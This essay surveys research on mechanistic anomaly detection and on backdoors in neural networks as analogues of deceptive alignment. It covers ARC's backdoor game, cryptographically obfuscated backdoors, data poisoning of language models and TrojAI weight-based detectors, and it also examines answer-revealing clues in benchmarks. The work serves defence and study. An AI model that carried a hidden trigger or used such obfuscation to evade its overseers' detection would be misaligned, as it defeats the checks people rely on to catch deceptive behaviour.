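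The toy problem of telling primes from Carmichael numbers has a shortcut, which is to copy the Rabin-Miller test from a textbook. A commenter on the post distinguished between an efficient algorithm that identifies the reason behind each output and an efficient procedure that takes any model and produces such an algorithm for it. Primality testing has such an algorithm, but nobody has a general procedure that starts from the Fermat test and arrives at a better one. MAD would need that kind of procedure, because a trained network has no textbook algorithm to copy.

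Christiano had already acknowledged this difficulty in the post. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found a reliable replacement in the 1970s. An automatic method would have to make the same discovery without using any facts about numbers, which he called a tall order.

He replied to the commenter that a procedure that works for every model is too much to ask, because someone could have obfuscated the model. He would settle for a procedure that also receives an advice string, as long as the advice is no harder to learn than the model. He argued that if training can find an obfuscated model, it should also be able to find the advice that undoes the obfuscation. For primes, he wants a program that takes the Fermat test, an explanation of why numbers pass it and some advice, and returns a correct primality test. The advice must be shorter than the test and the explanation together.

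The length limit is meant to stop a solver from writing the Rabin-Miller test into the advice. It may be a weak safeguard, because both tests take only a few lines of code, and whether the better one fits could depend on the programming language or how wordy the explanation is.

The post suggests that ideal advice would point to certain parts of the Fermat test and say "randomize these parts". Determinants show how this could work. The determinant of a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. It is zero for the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0) because both products contain a zero. It is also zero for (1, 2) and (2, 4), but only because the two products happen to be equal. Replacing every nonzero entry with a new random number distinguishes these cases, because the first determinant stays zero and the second almost never does. Christiano thought someone might find a similar description of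 the AKS test, which would make him meaningfully more optimistic.

Another commenter argued that the example shows a lack of capability. In their view, the AI can't learn to recognise Carmichael numbers if the training data contains none, and the remedy is better data. Christiano answered that the AI doesn't need to recognise a Carmichael number to choose one, since it can keep trying numbers until one passes. I think Christiano is right about the danger, but the commenter has a point about the analogy, because an AI that plans an elaborate way to deceive its sensors would normally have some representation of what it is doing.

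It is also unclear whether primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons. The divisibility condition explains both, and a detector that used it as its explanation would have no basis for flagging 561. Christiano listed this as a possible solution, since someone might find a precise sense in which the two kinds of number share a mechanism while sensor tampering does not. If no such sense exists and some mechanisms are indistinguishable, the problem extends beyond MAD. Rewarding a reporter for honesty would not help, because training could not find a distinguisher that doesn't exist, and interpretability research would fail for the same reason.

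### The backdoor game

The primality example never defines a "mechanism". *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) replaces the term with a game about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why backdoors are relevant. An AI system might behave well in training and badly once it detects some clue that training is over, and that clue would act like a trigger.

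The functions in the game take n bits and return 0 or 1, and they all belong to a class F that both players know. The moves are:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\*. It must disagree with f at x\*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
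4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw more inputs from D, and must say which case it is.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The defender only has to judge one input at a time. Determining whether a model contains a backdoor anywhere would be too hard, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already shown how to plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model can reveal.

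The second move matters most. Suppose F contains 1,024 functions, one for each ten-bit input, each returning 1 only on its own input, and D is uniform. The attacker starts with some f and then learns x\*. To change the output at x\*, the attacker almost always has to switch to the function that returns 1 there. So the defender can reject whenever the output is 1, and will be wrong about once in 1,024 games.

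If the attacker could see x\* before choosing f, the defender could only guess. The attacker would choose the f that returns 1 at x\*, then an f\* that returns 1 at some other random input, which removes a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would see a random function from the class and an unrelated random input. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which studies a related game where the attacker chooses the inputs, notes that the random trigger makes defence easier.

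### Winning without looking inside

The general defence is to relearn the function. The defender runs the given function on a fairly small random sample of inputs, trains a new function on the results, and uses it to predict the output at the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and rejects the input if the majority prediction differs from the given function's output.

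This works because a small sample will usually miss the inputs where f and f\* differ. The sample is then identical to one from f, so the new function predicts f's output at x\*.

How well it works depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of functions that return 1 inside some interval on a line and 0 outside it has VC dimension 2. These functions can label two points in all four ways, but they can't label the outer two of three points 1 and the middle one 0, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

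Christiano and colleagues proved that, for a class of VC dimension d, the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Confidence therefore approaches 1 only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. For d = 10 and ε = 1/10,000, each sample has 2,000 inputs, and the chance that it includes one where f and f\* differ is at most 1 in 5. Voting makes those bad samples harmless. The proof then guarantees that the defender wins at least about 98.5 per cent of games, while a clever attacker can hold any defender to 99.955 per cent.

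The attacker's side of the proof uses a set of d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker picks a random labelling and flips the label at x\*. The result is also a random labelling, so it has nothing unusual for a defender to detect.

A tiny example shows what goes wrong when ε is too large. A researcher who later tried to extend the game considered four functions whose outputs on six inputs are:

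- 011011
- 001110
- 100100
- 110001

Each function differs from its two neighbours in the list (the last is next to the first) on three inputs. If ε is 1/2, the attacker can switch to either neighbour, and for any x\* exactly one of them has a different output there. The other neighbour has the same output as the original function, so the majority output of the three is always the original function's own. A defender who flags an output only when most of the similar functions differ from it would therefore never flag anything. If all four functions and all six inputs are equally likely, no defender can do better than guessing.

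For a neural network, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters. ARC argues that a deceptive model would probably satisfy the limit on ε, because ordinary training would detect and correct more frequent misbehaviour. The theorem then appears to imply that defence is possible, at least for a defender with unlimited computing time.

ARC does not regard this as a solution to the problem that motivated the game. Relearning avoids the trigger because the trigger was chosen at random. A deceptive model would choose its own moment to misbehave, and training a new model from scratch could make it deceptive for the same reasons as the old one. ARC concludes that the strategy seems to exploit this flaw in the analogy. The defence follows the rules and has a proof, but it does not explain why the function gave its output.

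Christiano and colleagues have more hope for another method, which works almost as well in the game. The defender draws a random function from the class, favouring those that agree with the given function on most inputs, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. For a neural network, this might only require small random changes to the weights instead of new training. The method might also detect odd behaviour that was already in f.

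### When defence is easier than learning

The optimal learner in the theorem can take exponential time, but a defender that has to finish in polynomial time can use an efficient learner instead. Christiano and colleagues show that a class is efficiently defendable whenever it is efficiently PAC learnable. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in it to any desired accuracy from random examples. This result requires ε to be smaller than some fixed polynomial bound.

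The converse is false. The first counterexample is a class of 2ⁿ random functions, which nobody can learn efficiently. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid f\*, and the defender wins by accepting everything. This is a little disappointing because there is never a backdoor to detect, so Christiano and colleagues changed the class to let each function have one exceptional input, with its output written into the function's description. The attacker now always has a move, but the defender can read the description and check whether the suspicious input is the exception.

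Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. For uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to count the bits read on the way to the leaf and reject the input if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, δ is 0.01 and ε is just under 1 in 10 billion. The defender rejects any input that needs 17 or more questions. A random input reaches a particular leaf at that depth with probability at most 1/2¹⁷, so the defender rejects a random input less than 0.8 per cent of the time. A backdoor has to be deep, because f and f\* disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as x\*. If those leaves are a and b questions deep, such inputs make up at least 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs. That fraction must stay below ε, so a + b must be at least 34. The leaf in f is nearly always at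 most 16 deep, and the leaf in f\* is then at least 18 deep.

This takes no longer than running the tree once, and it never tries another input. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic", because it uses how the function computed its answer. It is much closer to what ARC wanted than relearning, but it depends on a convenient property of trees, that a rare case has to sit at the end of a long path.

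Logical formulas don't have that property. One might hope to find a backdoor in a formula by looking for a gate with an unusual combination of inputs, but Thomas Read found a counterexample. With four bits, the original formula is x₄ AND x₃, and the backdoored one is

((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂ OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃.

The second formula simplifies to (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₃), so the two formulas disagree only on 1110. The same pattern works for any number of bits. With 40 bits, the trigger is one input in about a trillion, but on random inputs every gate still receives each combination of input values at least an eighth of the time. The rare event is easy to see in the simplified formula, so a defender might need to rewrite formulas before inspecting them.

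Christiano and colleagues left open whether polynomial-size formulas are efficiently defendable. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these formulas are not efficiently learnable, so an efficient defence could not work by relearning them.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues studied a related problem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), where the defender tries to repair a model without finding out whether it has a backdoor. They show that, for general distributions, this can't be done with substantially fewer examples than it takes to learn a clean model from scratch. Particular cases can be much easier, because the defender can choose inputs and see what the suspect model outputs. For instance, cryptographers believe that no algorithm can efficiently learn parity functions (whether the sum of certain bits is odd) from noisy random examples, but an algorithm that chooses its own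 inputs can learn them efficiently.

### Circuits that hide the change

Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable, so the attacker wins for general circuits. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that obfuscation can make two circuits with the same behaviour indistinguishable to any efficient observer.

The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, and obfuscates a circuit that computes it to get f. After seeing x\*, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it gives the right output everywhere except at x\* and reveals nothing about the right output there. The attacker then builds a circuit with the punctured key, hard-codes the wrong output for x\*, and obfuscates the result to get f\*.

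To see why the defender fails, consider a third circuit with the punctured key and the correct output written in. It behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f\* only in one written-in bit, and a defender with just the punctured key can't tell whether that bit is right. So no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even though f and f\* do differ on a single input.

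Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce this construction. ARC still takes the result seriously because trained networks are already obfuscated in the looser sense that people can't read them. It also sees a way around the result. A defender with the original key could easily detect the change, and developers might get something like that key by watching the network train. Christiano's reply about advice strings relied on much the same idea.

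ARC suggested several changes to the game that would bring it closer to deceptive alignment. The rules could require f to be learned from data, limit how much computation the attacker can use, or show the defender a record of the attacker's computation. They could also let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it satisfies some condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

### Backdoors that enter through the data

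*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies an attacker who can't write the function directly. The attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, but can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. Any training procedure that installs the rule has, in effect, learned it from those examples. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

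Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. When the training data contained 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models followed this rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy on new lists, and the defenders recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy.

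Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the products, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Both sides stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The attackers' models classified 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

This result doesn't cover the obfuscated backdoor, because its attacker chooses the circuit directly. The defender also gets much more help than in ARC's game, in the form of a representative set of inputs labelled to show which are triggers. In a further experiment, Kaneko tried to do without these labels. A trigger was any text containing all of k secret strings, and the defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then watched how the backdoored model responded. This worked well for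 up to about eight strings, but with ten, most runs failed to recover the rule to 95 per cent accuracy within 10,000 examples. Developers worried about a deceptive model would have a harder task still, since they may never have seen it misbehave.

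## Building the instances: clues left in machine-learning benchmarks

Most of ARC's toy problems fit in a few lines, but a machine-learning benchmark needs hundreds or thousands of instances. Its designers generate them with a program, label existing recordings, or pay people to write them. Any of these methods can leave a clue to the answer, like the slightly darker footage in the invented vault example.

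One way to look for clues is to test a partial-input baseline, a solver that isn't given the information the task is supposed to depend on. If it does better than guessing, the rest of the input must contain clues to the answers. A solver given the full input can also reveal a problem if it does well despite being too simple to do the task as intended.

### Anomalies that one line of code can find

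A time series is a list of measurements in order, such as the hourly traffic on a website. An anomaly detector has to mark the points where something unusual happened. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined popular test collections from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a research lab. They called a problem trivial if one line of standard code in the programming language MATLAB solves it. The line may use basic operations such as means, maximums and differences, as well as constants worked out from the data, but no ready-made learning algorithms.

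One such line is

diff(TS) > b

where TS is the series, diff gives the change from each measurement to the next, and b is a constant. For the series 10, 11, 10, 12, 11, 30, 11, the changes are 1, −1, 2, −1, 19 and −19, so with b = 5 the line flags only the jump to 30. Slightly longer lines compare each change with the average and spread of the changes around it.

With lines like these, Wu and Keogh solved 316 of the 367 series in the Yahoo collection, or 86.1 per cent. For 193 of them, a fixed threshold on the change or its absolute size was enough. They solved a smaller share of the series recorded from real systems, 44 out of 67.

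Wu and Keogh used the labels to search for the best constants for their one-line detectors, separately for each series. A real detector wouldn't get that help, and one with constants fixed in advance might do much worse. Even so, a high score on the Yahoo collection is weak evidence for a complicated detector, since a threshold could have found most of the same anomalies.

A threshold can also be a reasonable detector, since a sudden jump often is a fault. In about half of the NASA examples, the anomaly differs from the normal values by orders of magnitude. Run-to-failure bias, as Wu and Keogh call it, is a clearer case of an accidental clue. Many machines record data until they break, so the anomalies tend to come near the end of the series. A program that always marks the last point has a good chance of being right without reading any measurements.

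Wu and Keogh also found unrealistic numbers of anomalies and doubtful labels. In some NASA series, more than half of the test data is one long anomaly. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day and a large street protest, so a detector that found only those seven would have scored zero.

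They proposed abandoning all four collections and released a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive. They asked hundreds of research groups for data and received none, so they built the archive themselves. Each series has exactly one anomaly, and the solver has to say where it is. For one series, they took the footsteps of a person with a limp and replaced a single right step with a left one. Nine out of ten volunteers could find it by eye. Another series is a pulse recording, and they confirmed its anomaly with a heart trace made at the same time, where the irregular beat was obvious. They kept a few series that one line of code can solve, because real faults are sometimes that simple.

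*PaAno* (2026), which presents a new detector, lists the archive's restriction to one anomaly per series among the unrealistic assumptions of older benchmarks. It uses TSB-AD, a 2024 collection that corrects inconsistent labels and drops this restriction. A solver who knows that a series contains exactly one anomaly only has to pick the strangest point, without deciding whether anything is wrong.

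### Sentences that reveal their own labels

In natural language inference, a solver reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true given the first, might be true, or contradicts it. To build SNLI, a set of about 550,000 such pairs, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence of each type. The instructions gave an example caption about two dogs running through a field. The sentence that had to be true was "There are animals outdoors", the one that might be true said puppies were running to catch a stick, and the contradiction said the pets were on a couch.

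In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the words and pairs of words in the second sentences. It got 67.0 per cent right, while always giving the most common label (the majority-class baseline) gets 34.3 per cent. On MultiNLI, a later set with more varied texts, the classifier got 52 to 54 per cent, against a baseline of about 35.

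The workers' habits explain much of this. To contradict a caption quickly, they wrote "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping, since a sleeping person can't be doing what the caption describes. To write something that had to be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For sentences that might be true, they added a detail or a reason, so these sentences were longer and used words like "tall" and "because". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits, because "animal" and "outdoors" were both cues.

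Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. It beat the majority-class baseline on six of them. Five of the ten show how much depends on the way the second sentences were made:

| Dataset | Source of the second sentences | Second sentence only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
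| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| SPR | Templates filled in from an older dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | A program replaced single words | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | A program replaced a pronoun with a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In FN+, the clue was grammar. Replacing a word with an unsuitable one often made the sentence ungrammatical, and ungrammatical sentences were usually labelled "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues found that only 20 per cent of 50 sentences the network had correctly labelled "not entailed" were grammatical, compared with 88 per cent of 50 it had correctly labelled "entailed".

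Ordinary knowledge of the world can explain the SPR result, because many of the second sentences make claims such as "Experts were sentient", which anyone can judge without reading the first sentence. A partial-input baseline can therefore succeed even without accidents in the data. The task still doesn't test what its designer wanted, and rewriting the sentences to remove verbal habits would fix only the accidents.

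To test how heavily stronger models relied on the clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their simple classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4 per cent on the easy examples and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. The drop shows that its overall score of 86.5 per cent overstated its ability. But a model that relied only on the clues the simple classifier used would have scored zero on the hard examples, so the leading models must have relied on more than those clues.

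Deleting the easy examples to repair such a dataset can create new clues. Suppose 100 second sentences contain the word "no", and 80 of them are contradictions. A classifier learns to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "no", and the designer deletes the 80 examples it gets right. None of the remaining 20 is a contradiction, so "no" now rules out that answer. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggested balancing the cues across the labels instead.

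They released the hard examples as separate test sets, but SNLI itself stayed in use. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that labels could also be predicted from second sentences written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences share cues that differ from those in the workers' sentences. In 2026, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* still listed "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main cues for contradiction in SNLI. Its remedy, giving less weight in training to examples whose labels can be predicted from the second sentence alone, raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage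 points.

### Wrong answers made from the right one

Programs that generate benchmarks can also leave clues to the answers. RAVEN, a 2019 benchmark, contains 70,000 computer-generated puzzles in the style of a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of drawings with the last one missing. The solver must work out the rules the rows follow and choose the missing drawing from eight options. The program that built RAVEN made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer, such as its shape, size or colour.

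This makes it possible to find the right answer by voting. Suppose there are only four options:

- a large grey triangle
- a large grey circle
- a large black triangle
- a small grey triangle

Three of the four answer choices are large, three are grey and three are triangles, so a solver can work out that the answer is the large grey triangle without seeing the grid.

In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2021), Hu and colleagues demonstrated the flaw by training a leading neural network on the answer options alone. It chose correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The same network had scored 91.4 per cent when given the whole puzzle.

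I-RAVEN, the repaired version, pairs the correct value of each of three attributes with one wrong value and uses every combination as an option. In the example, the shapes would be large or small, grey or black, and triangles or circles, which makes eight options. Each value now appears four times, so picking the most common values no longer gives the answer. Accuracy fell to 14.2 per cent, close to guessing, for the network that saw only the options, and to 46.1 per cent for the network that saw the whole puzzle.

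Another repair, RAVEN-FAIR, also starts from the right answer, but makes each new option by altering a randomly chosen option already in the set. This hides the right answer less well than I-RAVEN does. In a set of three options, suppose A is the right answer, B is an altered version of A, and C is an altered version of either A or B. If the two changes affect different attributes, the options form a chain in which neighbours differ by one change. A and B are equally likely to be in the middle, so a solver who always picks the middle option is right in half of the puzzles, compared with a third by guessing. I-RAVEN avoids this because all eight options have the same relation to the rest of the set. I-RAVEN-X (2025) extends I-RAVEN into a harder test for language models, with longer rows and a wider range of values.

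### Training on the test questions

A designer who knows about voting can check for it, but other clues are harder to guess in advance. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose using a model to find them. They studied benchmarks of questions about images or videos. One of these, VSI-Bench, has 5,130 questions about the layout of rooms, most of them produced from templates.

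Their method splits the test questions into five parts. A language model that can't see the videos trains on the questions and answers in four parts and then answers the fifth, repeating this until it has answered every question. This training raised its average score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench, another benchmark built from templates. The clues were often very simple. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. In the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and bookcases are the closer object in none of the 42 that mention them.

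The usual blind test, which only asks an existing model to answer without the image, can miss such patterns. Without training, the model scored about 25 per cent both on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and on MMStar, a benchmark that already excluded questions language models could answer blind. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. Training added nothing on MMMU, a set of questions that require specialist knowledge, yet the 2024 model GPT-4o scored 52.3 per cent on its multiple-choice questions without the image, probably from what it already knew.

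A model can learn these patterns without access to the test set. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from the same templates, and its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points. Without the videos, its score rose by 18.8 points. Most of the apparent progress in understanding rooms may therefore have come from better predicting the answers from the text.

Brown and colleagues made VSI-Bench-Debiased by removing 54 per cent of the questions, using hand-written rules for each question type. The trained model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. Clues remain, and Brown and colleagues did not repeat their own test on the reduced set. They offer it as a separate benchmark, partly because it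 has a different mix of questions.

Similar flaws keep appearing in new benchmarks. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical image questions, found that a program trained only on the answer options beat chance on every dataset audited. A program also given the question, but no image, got 53.75 per cent right. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), a model scored 100 per cent without images on a multiple-choice task about volume that always used the same layout.

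Passing a partial-input test doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound. As Brown and colleagues point out, a stronger solver might find more clues, and no such test can detect a clue in the withheld part of the input. In the vault example, the brightness clue is in the videos, so a solver denied them would do no better than chance, and the designer might wrongly conclude that the task requires an explanation of the model.

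### Puzzles that a search could solve

François Chollet published the ARC-AGI puzzles (unrelated to the Alignment Research Center) in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. They were supposed to resist any kind of preparation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

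The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, used brute-force search. A programmer writes a list of basic grid operations, such as mirroring, cropping and recolouring, and a computer tries sequences of them until one reproduces all the example pairs. Suppose an example changes a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) into one with rows (3, 1) and (4, 2), where each number stands for a colour. Mirroring the grid left to right gives (2, 1) and (4, 3), and swapping rows and columns gives (1, 3) and (2, 4), so neither works alone. Swapping and then mirroring gives the right grid, so the search finds a quarter turn by trying combinations, without any concept of rotation.

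According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), the program in second place had 50 hand-made operations and searched for good sequences of them with a method modelled on evolution. A computer can quickly check all 125,000 sequences of three operations, but there are about 39 trillion sequences of eight. Brute force therefore works only when the rule can be written as a short sequence of the chosen operations. The winner doubted that the program brought anyone closer to general intelligence.

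That program solved 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) later reported that teams using some form of brute-force search had between them solved 49 per cent. It concluded that a large share of the puzzles were of little use for measuring progress towards general intelligence. The 49 per cent somewhat overstates what a single brute-force program could score, because such a program would have to choose between the teams' conflicting answers with only two attempts per puzzle. The best single entry of this type eventually reached 40 per cent.

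*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the second version, made the rules longer and more varied. A puzzle may combine several rules, apply a rule in steps that depend on one another, or change the rule depending on something else in the grid. Reviewers also removed puzzles that were so alike that a program written for one would probably solve another. At least two people solved each remaining puzzle. The 2020 winner's score fell from 17.0 per cent on one of the old version's hidden sets to 1.6 per cent on the new version. But the score of OpenAI's o3 model also fell, from 53.0 to 3.0 per cent. Since the new puzzles were harder for other methods too, the winner's lower score doesn't show that the designers had removed a weakness specific to brute force.

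A different shortcut then became practical. A language model can invent millions of new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The hidden puzzles are then less unfamiliar to it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the third version, reports a sign that this had happened, by accident or on purpose. In a test of Google's Gemini 3 on the older puzzles, the prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still translated the numbers into the colours that ARC-AGI uses.

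The third version replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The makers designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones, so that training on imitations of the public games should help less. They score each level by the number of actions taken, to discourage blind trial and error. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1 per cent. The makers also ran programs that pressed buttons at random, and rejected levels that such a program would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, though they were somewhat more lenient with introductory levels.

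Only actions in the game count, so an agent can still search freely in its own simulation of the game. To build that simulation, it first has to work out how the game behaves, which is much of what the designers wanted to test. The 2020 programs could skip this step because they could check each guess immediately against the example pairs.

Entrants have since largely solved both newer versions. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in the contest that ended in December 2026. The best score was 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent a year earlier. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent. Its entry had also led at the halfway stage, when ARC Prize (2026) described it as a small language model that plays by writing and running code. The team had found that the model played worse with hand-made tools, which were the basis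 of the 2020 programs.

Leading commercial models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software for running it, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with a different setup, according to an EconoTimes report from October 2026. The games were the same, so the 37-point difference reflects the setup.

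## Planting anomalies in networks: contests won by reading statistics of the weights

In contests on backdoor detection, each instance is a whole neural network, and the solver can read all of its weights. The weights have much more room for clues than a sentence or a puzzle does.

Backdoors are useful for testing methods for detecting hidden behaviour, because whoever plants one knows what the method should find. In a typical contest, the organisers train many networks, plant a backdoor in about half of them, and release some labelled as clean or backdoored. Entrants use these to build a detector, and the organisers score it on new networks.

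The largest series of such contests was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 networks across its rounds in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, from small malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 networks for training detectors and 200 that the organisers kept back for testing. Detectors ran on computers at NIST, the US standards institute, with no internet connection, so entrants couldn't inspect the test networks by hand.

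In the image rounds, a trigger might be a coloured polygon on a traffic sign or a filter that tints the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. To make sure a network learned such a condition, the organisers also put the polygon on other signs during training and kept those signs' correct labels.

The expected approach is to look for the trigger, or for the mechanism inside the network that responds to it. A method called trigger inversion looks for the trigger. It changes the pixels of clean images step by step to push the network towards some wrong answer, and searches for a small change that works on many images. This takes a lot of computation, and it can raise false alarms because small changes can fool clean networks too. Reese and colleagues still judge it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the networks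 grew. The main alternative was to compute statistics of the weights without running the network.

### A classifier that reads the weights

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested whether backdoored networks have larger weights, as one might expect because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. In image networks from TrojAI's round 11, they measured the size of each table of weights by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The average norms of clean and backdoored networks overlapped so much that a detector based on them did no better than guessing.

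But the norms did contain information. Huster and colleagues gave the norm of each table to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it classified 64 per cent of held-out networks correctly. They acknowledged that they had no strong reason why these features should work.

Their main detector uses the weights themselves. It works like this:

1. Treat every weight as a feature. Networks with the same architecture have the same weights in the same places, so the detector can compare the millionth weight of one with the millionth weight of another.
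2. Subtract the weights of a reference model, the public network from which all the others started, and rescale each table by its standard deviation.
3. Train a small classifier on each table separately, test it on networks left out of its training, and keep the 25 tables that do best.
4. Within those tables, measure how well each single weight separates clean from backdoored networks, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
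5. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 1,000 values by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the network has a backdoor.

Subtracting the reference model shifts all the networks by the same amount, so by itself it can't make them easier to separate with a linear rule. But it helped when combined with rescaling. In round 15, for example, the AUC was 0.97 with the subtraction and 0.90 without.

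The third step stops a table of 20 million weights from crowding out a table of 64 that may be more informative. It also gives some protection against chance correlations. Suppose a network has 25 million weights and there are 40 training networks, half of them backdoored. Even if the weights were unrelated to the backdoors, thousands would have an AUC above 0.8 or below 0.2 by chance. A detector built on those weights would score very well on the training networks and fail on new ones.

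For networks that start from random weights, Huster and colleagues also sorted the weights in each table. The units in a layer have no natural order, so two networks can compute the same function with their units in different places. If one table contains the weights 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9 and another contains 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5, comparing them position by position is meaningless. Sorting turns both into −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The first feature is then always the smallest weight in the table, whichever unit it came from.

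For each round, the table gives the AUC of Huster and colleagues' standard detector, which doesn't sort, and of the best competing entry. Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round, while their competitors generally adapted theirs.

| TrojAI round | Task | Linear classifier | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
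| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the test networks had different triggers from the training networks and came from a different distribution. The classifier performed close to chance, and so did all six variants of it that Huster and colleagues tried. Only one team scored above 0.8, and it used a form of trigger inversion.

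Round 9 was difficult for another reason, a shortage of training networks. It had three language tasks with three architectures each, and every combination needed its own classifier, so each classifier had only about 23 networks to learn from. Many did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added the published test networks to the training set and scored the classifiers on the remaining ones, the average AUC was 0.77. They estimate that the method generally needs about 50 training networks.

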